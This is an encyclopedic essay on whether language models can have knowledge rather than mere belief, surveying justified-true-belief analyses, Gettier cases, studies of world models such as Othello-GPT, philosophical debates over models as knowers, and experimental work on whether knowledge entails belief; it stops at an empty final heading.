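# Whether language models have knowledge and not merely belief

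## What it means to say that a language model knows something

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People often say that a model knows the capital of France, or that it does not know about last week's news. Whether such statements can be literally true is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. The answer depends on what knowing is and on what happens when a model answers a question.

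The knowledge at issue is propositional knowledge, or knowing that something is the case. It differs from knowing a person or a city and, on many views, from knowing how to ride a bicycle.

A correct answer alone does not settle whether a language model knows something. Suppose a user asks a model where the Koraku-en Garden is, and it answers "Okayama". The answer is correct. MLIT's *Introduction to Okayama Korakuen Garden*, a page from Japan's ministry for land, infrastructure, transport and tourism, places the garden behind Okayama Castle. But the location is easy to get wrong, because Tokyo has a garden with nearly the same name, the Koishikawa Korakuen.

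### Knowledge as justified true belief

Much of the modern debate starts from an analysis with three conditions. In the version that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), a subject S knows that P if and only if:

- it is true that P;
- S believes that P; and
- S is justified in believing that P.

The truth condition is the least controversial. Nobody can know that 84 is a prime number, because it isn't one. Philosophers call knowledge factive, meaning that one can know only what is true, even though one can believe what is false. A model that answers "Tokyo" therefore does not know where the garden is, however confident it is.

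In this analysis, belief means outright belief, which is closer to having settled a question than to thinking an answer probable. A football fan who thinks the home team will probably win, but takes the chance of a loss seriously, does not yet believe outright that it will win.

The justification condition rules out lucky guesses. If William tosses a coin and feels sure, for no reason, that it will land tails, he does not know that it will, even if it does. Justification is whatever makes a belief well founded rather than a guess. A belief can be justified even if no one has ever argued for it. Most people know that five plus five equals ten but could not say how they would defend that claim.

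Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is available to the subject, such as experiences and evidence. Externalists hold that facts unavailable to the subject can matter too, such as whether the process that formed the belief usually produces true beliefs. The difference matters for language models because a researcher can measure how often a model answers correctly without settling whether it has anything like evidence or experience.

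In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a paper arguing that the three conditions are not enough for knowledge. Roderick Chisholm gave a well-known example of the same type, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* retells. You are standing outside a field and see what looks exactly like a sheep, so you believe there is a sheep in the field. The animal you see is a dog disguised as a sheep, but there is a real sheep in the field, hidden behind a hill. Your belief is true and you have good evidence for it, yet almost all epistemologists deny that you know there is a sheep in the field. Your belief is true only by luck, because without the hidden sheep you would have believed the same thing on the same evidence and been wrong.

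Philosophers have since proposed many repairs, and none has won general acceptance. They also disagree about how traditional the three-part analysis was. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the answer epistemologists would routinely have given before Gettier, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls its wide acceptance a convenient fiction and credits the analysis mainly to its critics. Most philosophers still think that truth, belief and some form of justification are each necessary for knowledge.

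There may also be a weaker, everyday sense of "know". The philosopher John Hawthorne points out that a teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may just want the number who answer "Vienna", whatever their justification. If this weaker sense exists, much casual talk about what models know could be true in that sense, provided that models have beliefs at all. Epistemologists who accept the weaker sense mostly agree that there is also a stronger one, which is their main subject.

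### How a model comes to answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. At its core is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If z(t) is the score of token t, then

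P(t) = exp(z(t)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary, and T is a setting called temperature. The program then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This drawing is called sampling. It continues until the answer is complete.

The weights get their values in training. In the first and largest stage, developers run the network over a huge quantity of text, much of it from the internet. At each position the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. If many pages mention the Koraku-en Garden together with Okayama, these adjustments make "Okayama" a probable continuation of a sentence about where the garden is. The weights do not hold a copy of those pages,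 and a researcher cannot look up the sentence about the garden in them as one could in an encyclopedia. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, point out that the weights are too few to memorise the training text, so training has to compress it.

Developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which makes an answer more probable if it earns a high score, for instance because human raters preferred it to another. Raters often prefer correct answers, but a wrong answer that they like also becomes more probable. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before the answer, and they produce this text one token at a time too.

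Suppose that after the words "The Koraku-en Garden is in the city of" a language model gives "Okayama" a probability of 0.90, "Tokyo" 0.07 and other tokens the remaining 0.03, at a temperature of 1. A user who repeats the request many times will get a wrong or odd continuation about once in ten tries. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Okayama" rises above 0.99. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the answer is "Okayama" every time. The weights are the same in all three cases, so one correct answer reveals little about how much more probable the model makes it than the alternatives.

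A model's answer can also depend on how a question is worded. Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It gave the right answer, a ball on a box, every time. When they replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", which leaves the physics unchanged, GPT-4 gave the wrong answer in eight of ten runs.

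### Five definitions of knowledge for models

Computer scientists who study language models have used the word "knowledge" loosely. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) traces one common usage to a 2019 paper by Petroni and colleagues, who counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly filled the gap in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". One correct completion is enough on this measure, but a model that answers "Berlin" may complete a paraphrase of the same sentence with "Hamburg".

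To replace this usage with a more exact one, the paper restates five philosophical accounts of knowledge in terms of a model M and a proposition p. It first defines two notions of belief. M believes p if it assigns p high confidence compared with the alternatives, so it must assign more confidence to "Okayama" than to "Tokyo" and other cities. The stricter notion, belief⁺, also requires M to believe everything that follows logically from p and nothing that implies p is false.

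| Label | M knows p if and only if | Philosopher cited |
|---|---|---|
| tb-knowledge (true belief) | p is true and M believes⁺ p | Crispin Sartwell |
| j-knowledge (justification) | p is true, M believes p, and M or its inference to p is partly interpretable, for example because M can give a rationale | Robert Nozick |
| g-knowledge (sui generis, "of its own kind") | M includes p in its knowledge bank | Timothy Williamson |
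| v-knowledge (virtue) | p is true, M believes p, and only truthfulness motivates the cause of that belief | Linda Zagzebski |
| p-knowledge (prediction) | M probably tb-knows p, and probably tb-knows the relevant propositions that believing p brings with it | J. L. Austin |

To have tb-knowledge that the garden is in Okayama, the model would have to be confident that the garden is in Japan and not be confident that it is in Tokyo, in addition to answering "Okayama".

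Fierro and colleagues tested some of the definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, using the proposition that platypuses are mammals. They asked the model a series of short questions, using greedy decoding. It answered that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur, as mammals do. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs, but that mammals do not. Because these last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, they concluded that the model did not tb-know that platypuses are mammals.

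The same model passed the test for j-knowledge. When asked for a step-by-step explanation, it defined mammals, listed the features that platypuses share with them, and placed platypuses among the monotremes, the mammals that lay eggs. The paper judged these steps correct and counted them as a justification. It also credited the model with p-knowledge, because the belief that mammals do not lay eggs, though strictly false, gives the right prediction for nearly every mammal.

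This small demonstration shows that the same model can count as knowing something under one definition of knowledge but not under another. It dates from 2024 and used a model that was modest even then, so it doesn't show how current models would do.

The failure on tb-knowledge is also open to dispute. "Mammals do not lay eggs" can mean that no mammal does, or it can be a rough generalisation like "birds fly", which people accept although they have heard of penguins. A zoologist might give the same short answer without contradiction. In its longer explanation, the model stated that some mammals lay eggs, so it is doubtful that it held the exceptionless belief on which the argument depends. The test also covered only one implied proposition for each condition, and the paper acknowledges that a proper test would sample many.

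Belief⁺ is very demanding. No mathematician believes every theorem that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so on this definition no mathematician would know the axioms. In the passage that the paper quotes, Sartwell requires only that a belief not stand entirely alone, so a model could meet his requirement and still fail the paper's version.

Two of the attributions in the table are weak. Nozick is an odd choice for the justified-true-belief account because he is known for a rival condition, sensitivity, on which a person who knows something would not have believed it if it were false. The paper also presents Gettier's 1963 article as a challenge to Nozick's definition, although Nozick's main work on the subject dates from 1981. The treatment of Williamson is more misleading. He holds that knowledge is a basic state of mind that cannot be broken down into belief plus other ingredients,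 which is not a claim about a store of propositions. The paper takes the idea of a knowledge box from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The paper's definition of g-knowledge also leaves out truth, so a model could g-know something false, which Williamson would reject. None of this affects the platypus test, which did not use g-knowledge. The paper itself advises against that definition because, if the bank holds whatever the model outputs, there is no difference between knowledge and assertion.

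### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues, who published their paper at a language processing conference in November 2024, also surveyed 105 people recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts. About half (50.4%) identified as philosophers and 36.2% as computer scientists. Respondents rated a plain-language version of each definition from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely).

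The virtue account had the most support overall, with 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists choosing 4 or 5. The justification account had equal support among computer scientists, but only 47% of philosophers agreed with it. True belief was accepted by 52% of computer scientists, while 49% of philosophers disagreed with it. The prediction account also did poorly among philosophers, 60% of whom disagreed with it, although the authors think it is the closest to how researchers test models in practice. They suspect that the word "useful" in their wording put some people off. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to test the virtue account on a model.

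The survey then asked directly about models.

| Question | Group | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models have knowledge now? | Philosophers | 11% | 54% |
| | Computer scientists | 34% | 31% |
| Can they have knowledge in theory? | Philosophers | 24% | 33% |
| | Computer scientists | 55% | 21% |

Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists surveyed denied that non-human entities can know things, though the question also covered animals. Doubts about language models must therefore have a more specific source.

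The figures need some caution because the respondents were volunteers and 11% of the philosophers is about six people. The answers also date from 2024 or earlier, and views on whether models know "now" may have changed as the models changed. Answers to the question about theory are probably less dated. On that question, 43% of the philosophers answered neither yes nor no. The form also let them reply that they were undecided, that the question was too unclear to answer, or that there was no fact of the matter.

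## Whether a model can be a knower or is only a tool

An encyclopedia contains the fact that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, but nobody thinks the encyclopedia knows it. A dog that goes to the right cupboard for its food plausibly knows where the food is. Few of the philosophers whom Fierro and colleagues surveyed ruled out all non-human knowers, so the dispute is largely about whether a language model is more like the encyclopedia or the dog. If a model is not the kind of thing that can know, making it more accurate will not give it knowledge.

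### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Yildirim and Paul, a cognitive scientist and a philosopher at Yale, take a middle position. They grant that language models have knowledge, but only what they call instrumental knowledge, which is knowledge of true propositions that a system has because of its abilities. For a language model, the central ability is giving coherent and mostly accurate answers to a wide range of prompts. In the version of their article published in 2024, they define instrumental knowledge more narrowly, as knowledge gained by using next-word generation as an instrument.

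They suggest that this ability comes from what they call task structure. Ordinary text contains many implicit tasks. For example, "TL;DR" signals that a summary is coming, and a sentence next to its French equivalent signals a translation. Identifying the task helps a model predict the next word, so training favours models that do this.

People usually have what Yildirim and Paul call worldly knowledge. Someone has worldly knowledge of a claim only if the claim is about real things and processes and the person uses a world model to grasp it. A world model is an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world, including what causes what. People can work out from how objects move that a ball balances more easily on a box than a box does on a ball. A language model might reach the same answer by comparing how plausible the two phrases are, given which words tend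 to occur together. That would explain why GPT-4 failed when "sphere" and "cube" replaced the more common words.

Paul extended the account to belief in January 2026. In this version, an instrumental belief is a state that guides the successful use of next-word generation, and reliability replaces justification. Each of the three traditional conditions (truth, belief and justification) then has a counterpart in a language model.

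A thermostat is a useful test of this proposal. It has a state that tracks the room's temperature and reliably guides it to turn on the heating. It generates no words, so it has no instrumental beliefs. Excluding it for that reason alone would be arbitrary, but a thermostat also has only one response to one quantity. A model with information about the Koraku-en Garden can use it to give directions, plan a trip or correct a tourist's mistake. This breadth comes in degrees, so the account excludes thermostats without drawing a sharp line.

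The contrast with human knowledge is harder to maintain. A student who has memorised a list of capitals knows that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, even if they couldn't find Mongolia on a map. Some ordinary knowledge therefore seems to need hardly any world model. Yildirim and Paul can accept this, because they think worldly knowledge also comes in degrees. A rough mental simulation is enough to predict whether a liquid will flow left or right, but tracing its path takes a more detailed one. Detailed world models take a lot of computation, so they expect a language model to have only as much worldly knowledge as helps with the common tasks in its training.

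### What experiments have found about world models

Paul also holds that language models do not seem to have world models. Whether this is right depends partly on how much we require of a world model. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, adapt Yildirim and Paul's definition into a minimal one, under which the representation must preserve the structure of what it represents and the system's success must depend on it. A mapping f from things to internal states preserves a relation R if, whenever R(a, b) holds, a matching relation R′(f(a), f(b)) holds between the corresponding states. A road map preserves relations of distance, since towns that are far apart in the country are far apart on the paper.

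The best-known evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on the moves of randomly generated games of the board game Othello. The training data included neither the rules nor pictures of the board, but the model learned to produce legal moves.

Researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes recovered the whole board. This alone would not show that the model used the information, so the researchers also altered the activity to change a square's state. The model's next moves changed to ones that were legal on the altered board.

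Othello-GPT therefore appears to have a world model in the minimal sense, but it may not have one in a stricter sense. Millière and Buckner report work from 2024 suggesting that it relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules, instead of one consistent procedure for tracking the board. There is also no evidence that it plans by playing out future moves, which many cognitive scientists would expect of a world model.

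Othello is much simpler than the world that ordinary text describes. Yildirim and Paul point out that the Othello experiment took more than a million training examples, although the game has only 64 squares and each could have its own token. Results from models trained on natural language were weaker. In one study they discuss, the similarities between colour words inside the models had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the similarities that people perceive, although colour is a simple domain and people write about it often. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024), a survey of research on world models, covers one study that found real spatial and temporal knowledge in language models and another that found their knowledge of cities was often coarse and inaccurate.

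These results come from models that are now old, and Yildirim and Paul expected the match to improve in larger ones. Some newer work shows more structure inside the networks. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 experiment in which a network trained on short symbolic programs first relied on shallow shortcuts and then learned a general procedure for tracking the value of each variable. Another 2025 study found that language models can form a general circuit for solving syllogisms, but that what they have learned about the world can override it when the two conflict.

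Both findings are evidence against the view that such networks only match familiar phrases, but neither shows a model of physical objects and their causes. Millière and Buckner also call it controversial whether language models use structures that correspond to the real world. Paul's claim is therefore defensible if a world model must support causal simulation and planning. Under the minimal definition, Othello-GPT shows that next-token training can produce a world model, but it remains open whether training on ordinary text does.

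### Maps, abacuses and other tools

Some critics hold that none of this evidence could make a language model a knower. In *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), a reply to Yildirim and Paul, Goddu, Noë and Thompson argue that language models should not be credited even with instrumental knowledge. They write that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic, because the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use these things. They think the same is true of language models, because models perform our tasks and have none of their own, and because a model's answers count as true and relevant only by our standards.

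The comparison shows that some very useful devices know nothing, but not that everything people use as a tool lacks knowledge. People train a guide dog to lead its owner home, and it plausibly knows the way. So the argument also needs the premise that a language model is only a tool. In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) call the unsupported step from "is an X" to "is just an X" the "just an X" fallacy. For example, Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player.

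A language model also differs from a map in producing answers that nobody wrote down in advance, but that is not enough to make something a knower. A pocket calculator does the same, and few people would say that it knows any arithmetic.

For Goddu and colleagues, the most important difference between the guide dog and a calculator is that the dog has needs of its own. They think humans learn by making the differences they need and want to make in their lives as social, biological organisms. But someone with no interest in Mongolia can still know its capital, so knowing a fact does not require having a use for it. Goddu and colleagues could reply that this person cares about other things, and that a being that cares about nothing has no standards of its own by which to be right or wrong. That is a substantial theory of what knowledge requires, but they mostly assert it in their two-page letter,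 which gives readers who do not already hold it little reason to accept it.

### Prediction, causes and experiments

Goddu and colleagues separately argue that no amount of prediction, from any number of observations, can support a grasp of what it is to make something happen. Someone who sees lights on a wall cycle twice through green, yellow and red can predict that green comes next without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the colours, or what would change them. Goddu and colleagues also object to the word "instrumental", because in psychology it usually describes what people and animals learn from the effects of their own actions, which is the opposite of passive prediction.

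As the example shows, watching the lights for longer would not reveal whether a traffic light or a projector with a timer was producing the sequence. But language models are trained on text that contains explanations and reports of experiments as well as sequences of events. People who read that the colours come from a traffic light learn the cause without going outside to check. Following the philosopher Alexander Bird, Gomes and Shyam (2024) argue more generally in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* that existing knowledge can serve as evidence for new knowledge just as well as direct experience can, so knowing about the world does not require direct contact with it.

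This reply works only if the reader already understands what a cause is. Goddu and colleagues think humans get that concept from their own and others' goal-directed actions, and they would deny that text alone could supply it. Even if they are right, their conclusion is broader than their argument supports. A system with no grasp of causes would lack causal knowledge, but they would need a further argument to show that it could not know that Berlin is the capital of Germany.

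The argument is weaker still against models that act. Developers now build agents by giving language models tools to run programs and look things up. Suppose an agent has to find out why a program crashes. It removes one line and runs the program, which crashes again. It restores that line and changes another, and the crash stops. The agent has changed something and observed the effect, which the person watching the lights never did. Reinforcement learning also adjusts a model's weights according to how well its own outputs turned out, which is closer to learning from action than to watching a sequence. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a model does nothing but predict tokens because its first stage of training rewarded prediction.

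The objection that the tasks are the user's and not the model's still applies after these changes, because it was the user who wanted the program repaired. Millière and Buckner discuss Patrick Butlin's proposal that a system is an agent if it can learn to select actions that help achieve a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably meet this condition. Most of them still get their goals from designers and do not develop an integrated set of their own, so on Butlin's account they lack desires in the fuller sense.

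Goddu and colleagues also write that language models "do not really do anything at all", which is hard to maintain about an agent that has just found the faulty line. Whether the agent knows which line was faulty then depends on whether a knower needs goals of its own, and running experiments does not settle that question.

### Starting from what models do

Cappelen and Dever think it is a mistake to begin with a theory of what a knower must be. Biologists could identify frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we ask Mandarin speakers to talk to her, without first settling what a language is. Cappelen and Dever propose to treat language models the same way, in an argument with two premises.

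The first premise is an observation. When a user asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it correctly. The second is a set of links between mental states:

- whatever consistently gives right answers to many different questions about a subject has some knowledge of it;
- whatever knows things also believes them;
- whatever answers questions performs actions, and whatever performs actions has intentions.

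Together these lead to the conclusion that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with knowledge, beliefs, desires and plans.

Cappelen and Dever do not claim that the links hold necessarily. A person standing over a corpse with a knife might be innocent, but the scene is still strong evidence of guilt. Similarly, they argue, the possibility of a mindless system that talks as we do shows only that the evidence could be misleading. Their view therefore differs from functionalism, the theory that to have a mental state is to have a state with the right causal role.

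Critics often argue that models lack something a mind needs. One of Cappelen and Dever's two replies is that the missing feature is not needed. For example, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller hold that language depends on being aware of what other people are attending to. Cappelen and Dever respond that some animals seem to communicate without such a sophisticated ability, so it cannot be a general requirement.

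Cappelen and Dever sometimes accept that a mind needs the feature a critic names, but reply that models have it. If a mind must perceive the world, perhaps a model does so through the text it receives. They also reverse objections. A critic may argue that models don't answer questions, because answering requires understanding and models understand nothing. Cappelen and Dever agree that answering requires understanding, but they argue that models do answer questions and therefore understand. They acknowledge that this is reasonable only if the evidence that models answer questions is stronger than the evidence that they don't understand.

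### Where the argument risks assuming its conclusion

The argument depends on what "answer" means in its first premise. A calculator that displays "4" has answered a question in a sense that implies no understanding. If that sense were enough, calculators would know arithmetic too. The argument therefore requires a sense that does imply understanding, but then the premise already assumes what Goddu and colleagues deny.

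Cappelen and Dever offer sceptics some independent support. They argue that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without them, and would be right well over 99% of the time. People constantly describe language models as saying and believing things, so on this argument their judgements are strong evidence that the models do.

That success rate comes from cases such as people, dogs, trees and refrigerators, and it may not carry over to language models. Cappelen and Dever consider whether people detect minds indirectly, by recognising a feature that usually accompanies them, such as being human. They concede that this method would be unreliable in cases where the feature and a mind don't occur together, but they doubt that people rely on it. Fluent conversation is another possible cue. Until recently almost everything that could hold a long conversation was a person,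 so relying on fluency would have caused few errors, but developers now train language models to converse fluently.

Cappelen and Dever reply that early chatbots did not fool people for long, and that people have now had far more contact with language models. They also consider whether even longer contact might reveal an illusion, and answer that nobody has given them a reason to take seriously the possibility that Claude, Anthropic's model, has no mental states. This answer comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the sceptic questions whether people's judgements about such systems are reliable.

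The links between mental states do not solve this problem. If we infer a model's beliefs, intentions and understanding all from the fact that it answers questions, they are not independent evidence that it answers questions in the demanding sense.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that sceptics' attempts to debunk talk of model minds often beg the question as well. Sceptics commonly point to simple failures, such as miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". But a model receives the word as a few tokens, not as letters, so the failure may be more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. The "sphere" and "cube" failure can't be explained away so easily, so it is better evidence that GPT-4 did not grasp the physics.

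Grzankowski and colleagues defend a more modest view than Cappelen and Dever. They hold that our ordinary practice of attributing mental states gives some reason to credit models with states that make few metaphysical demands, such as knowledge and belief, unless other evidence defeats the attribution. They advise more caution about conscious experience. Their view fits the evidence better than the claim that ChatGPT is a complete agent, because it allows a model to know some things and not others. It will not persuade Goddu and colleagues, who think that only agents can know anything and that no language model is an agent.

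## Whether knowledge requires belief

Some people who readily say that a model knows the capital of Mongolia would hesitate to say that it believes anything. The argument that they cannot have it both ways has two premises:

- whoever knows that something is the case also believes that it is;
- it is doubtful whether language models believe anything.

If both are right, it is at least as doubtful whether models know anything. This is a matter of simple probability. If a model believes p in every situation in which it knows p, then

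P(the model knows p) ≤ P(the model believes p).

Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that a model believes Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia cannot consistently think there is more than a 30% chance that the model knows this.

Most epistemologists accept the first premise, that knowledge requires belief, which philosophers call the entailment thesis. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, complain that its defenders seldom argue for it but mostly treat it as obvious and wait for a convincing counterexample.

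The second premise is especially plausible for a model that contradicts itself. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Mongolia is" with "Ulaanbaatar" in 98 of 100 runs, but answers "no" in 90 of 100 runs when a user asks "Is Ulaanbaatar the capital of Mongolia?" It seems wrong to say without qualification that this model believes Ulaanbaatar is the capital, but its correct completions are not accidental.

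### Knowledge-first epistemology

One apparent way out is to start from knowledge and leave belief aside. The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson is the best-known defender of starting from knowledge, an approach called knowledge-first epistemology. He claims that nobody can analyse knowledge into belief plus other conditions. People sometimes take him to mean that one can know something without believing it, but that is a different claim.

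Williamson (2015), in *Knowledge and belief*, uses the example of crimson to explain how all knowledge may be true belief without there being an X for which "knowledge = true belief + X". Everything crimson is red and some red things are not crimson, but it doesn't follow that there is a property Y for which "crimson = red + Y" is a useful definition. The only natural candidate for Y is being crimson, which makes the definition circular.

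In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson holds that knowing is the most general factive mental state. Seeing that it is raining is factive, because nobody can see that it is raining when it isn't, and so is remembering that it rained. Anyone in such a state knows the thing in question, so knowing is what these states have in common. He then explains belief in terms of knowledge. Believing p, he writes, is roughly "treating p as if one knew p" (quoted in Antognazza, *The Distinction in Kind between Knowledge and Belief*, 2020). For example, a thirsty person who wrongly believes that a glass contains water reaches for it just as someone who knew would.

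If knowing is a factive state of mind, two minds can differ even when everything inside the head is the same. Williamson's example is a pilot who knows that he is flying above the Atlantic. In a perfect simulator, the same pilot would believe this but not know it. Similarly, the capital of Kazakhstan was called Nur-Sultan in 2021, and a model trained that year could perhaps have known this. In 2022 the city became Astana again. A copy of the model with the same weights would still give the old name, but it would no longer know what the capital is called. Inspecting the weights alone therefore cannot show that a model knows something.

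Fierro and colleagues mistakenly describe Williamson's view as relativist, with truth depending on the agent. Williamson says that people who once believed they knew the earth was flat were wrong about its shape and wrong that they knew it, so he does not treat truth as depending on the agent.

Williamson accepts the entailment thesis, that knowledge requires belief, as "a good working hypothesis". In *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, Williamson (2020) notes that philosophers usually take the thesis to concern outright belief and not a mere degree of belief. His approach therefore offers no way to credit a model with knowledge while denying it beliefs. But it encourages arguing from knowledge to belief, since strong evidence that a model knows something is also evidence that it believes it. Cappelen and Dever argue in this direction, accepting the entailment thesis and inferring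 a model's beliefs from its knowledge.

Williamson's account of belief does not clearly settle whether the model that contradicts itself believes that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. The model treats this as known when it completes the sentence, but not when it answers the direct question.

Antognazza rejects the first premise more radically than most, arguing that nobody can both know and believe the same thing at the same time and in the same respect. She finds this view in a long tradition that includes Plato and Thomas Aquinas, who held that we "see" what we know but not what we believe. Her account is unlikely to support the claim that language models have knowledge, because it requires the thing known to be directly present to the mind. A model that has learned about Mongolia from text looks more like someone who has taken another person's word for it.

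### The unconfident examinee

The philosopher Colin Radford published the best-known case for knowledge without belief in 1966. A student named Jean is sure he knows no English history. When he is asked for the dates of events such as the death of Queen Elizabeth, he gives many correct answers, although he feels that he is guessing. Jean is surprised and concludes that he knew some history after all. Radford agreed, and thought it plausible that Jean had known the date of Elizabeth's death without believing it.

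Many philosophers replied that Jean does not know the date because he does not believe it. This reply is consistent, but it uses the entailment thesis to decide a case that Radford offered as a test of it. David Armstrong replied more cautiously that the case is too unclear to test any theory.

Williamson replies with a pair of cases. Kerry once read a good history of China and has forgotten doing so. In a quiz, answers about Chinese history pop into her head, and she offers them as random guesses. They are all correct, because memory traces from the book produced them. Terry's case is the same, except that his book was full of mistakes and all his answers are wrong. Terry cannot know his answers, because only truths can be known. Williamson argues that if Kerry unconsciously knows her answers, then Terry unconsciously believes his. But Kerry is no less sincere than Terry, so she must unconsciously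 believe hers too.

The argument also applies to models. Imagine two models with the same design, one trained on accurate pages about Mongolia and the other on pages that consistently give the wrong capital. Each completes "The capital of Mongolia is" with the city named in its training pages, but rejects that answer when asked directly. If the second model's completion shows a false belief, the first model's shows a true one.

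A defender of Radford can reply that Terry doesn't believe his answers. Perhaps he merely stores misinformation, as Kerry stores information, without either of them believing it. Some evidence suggests that people are reluctant to attribute belief in similar cases. When Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel told a version of the exam story in which the student writes a wrong date, only 27% of respondents said that she believed it. In their story, though, the wrong date doesn't come from a bad book, as Terry's answers do.

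### What people say about the cases

Radford suspected that philosophers rejected his example because they had learned the traditional analysis from a narrow range of cases. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested this by giving short stories to passersby on a university campus in Wisconsin. Each person read one story and answered one question, either whether the character knew something or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

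| Story | "Knows" | "Believes" |
|---|---|---|
| Kate has studied the date of Queen Elizabeth's death, panics in the exam and writes "1603" as a guess | 87% | 37% |
| Ben has read that a bridge is closed but absent-mindedly drives towards it | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet, a professor, has good evidence that athletes are as able as her other students but treats them as less able | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie has just watched a film about creatures hatching in taps and shouts when a friend turns one on | 83% | 30% |
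| Tim insists that his wife is faithful despite overwhelming evidence of her affair | 87% | 67% |

Overall, 77% attributed knowledge and 41% attributed belief. The differences for Ben and Tim were not statistically significant individually. Of 40 other people asked whether someone can know that something is true without believing it, 21 said yes. Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2012), in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)*, ran four further studies and also concluded that the entailment thesis should not be the default view.

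These results show that separating knowledge from belief is not eccentric. They are weaker evidence that someone can actually know something without believing it, partly because the answers depend on the wording. When the question was whether Kate "thinks" that the queen died in 1603, 77% said yes. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that some people took "thinks" to mean "guesses" or "suspects", which is possible. But "think" is the more common English word for what philosophers call belief, so the result for Kate is less secure than it appears in the table.

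The self-contradicting model is also more like Tim than Kate. Kate has lost confidence in the date but does not deny it, whereas Tim rejects the truth when someone puts it to him, even though some of his other behaviour reflects it. Most people asked whether Tim knows the truth said yes, but so did most of a separate group asked whether he believes it. The closest human case is therefore one of the weakest examples of knowledge without belief.

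### Attributing knowledge before belief

Psychological research also suggests that people do not work out what someone knows by first working out what they believe. *Knowledge before belief* (Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on apes, monkeys, infants and adults, and concludes that attributing knowledge is more basic than attributing belief.

In one experiment, chimpanzees competed for food with another chimpanzee. They were more willing to go for the better food if the competitor had not seen where it ended up, so they distinguished knowledge from ignorance. But they did not distinguish an ignorant competitor from one with a false belief about where the food was. In another experiment, rhesus monkeys looked longer when a person who had watched an object go into one box reached for the other. When the object moved while the person was looking away, the monkeys seemed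 to have no expectation about where the person would reach.

Human development follows a similar order. By about six months, infants take account of what another person has or hasn't seen. At three, children can often say what someone else knows, but they usually cannot say where someone with a false belief will look until they are four or older. Adults in one study were faster to judge whether a character "knows" something than whether the character "thinks" it. The same was true of French speakers, although the French verb for "think" is more common than the one for "know".

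The evidence that the ability to attribute knowledge emerges early is stronger than the evidence that the ability to attribute belief does not. Phillips and colleagues report that three sets of studies suggest great apes have some understanding of false belief, and that researchers disagree about infants because several key experiments have failed to replicate. Sobel (2021), in *There's more to consider than knowledge and belief*, points to cases where belief seems to come before knowledge in development. Rakoczy and Proft (2022), in *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, answer "yes and no", depending on the type of knowledge. Westra, in *Why is knowledge faster than (true) belief?*, accepts that knowledge attribution is faster but objects that Phillips and colleagues do not explain why.

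Other commentators question how sharply knowledge and belief differ. Bender and Gatewood hold in *Knowledge is belief* that they are not separate categories. Nagel (2020) observes in *The distinctive character of knowledge* that because knowledge entails true belief, it can be hard to explain why we see an action as driven by one and not the other.

All this research concerns how people and animals attribute knowledge, so it does not show that anyone can know something without believing it. Similarly, a person may recognise that an animal is a dog faster than they recognise that it is a mammal, but every dog is a mammal. The findings bear more directly on whether knowledge can be analysed in terms of belief. Antilici explains in *Knowledge First* that if the concept of belief were part of the concept of knowledge, children should acquire the concept of belief first. Williamson had already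 noted in 2000 that they seem not to.

The research may also help explain why people talk about models as they do. Phillips and colleagues suggest that people attribute knowledge mainly to learn from others about the world. A user who wants to know the capital of Mongolia has the same aim, and can ask what a model knows without wondering what it believes. A user who sees only the correct completion will probably say that the model knows the answer, but will have made that quick judgement without considering the model's denial in the other format.

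### Belief as stored information

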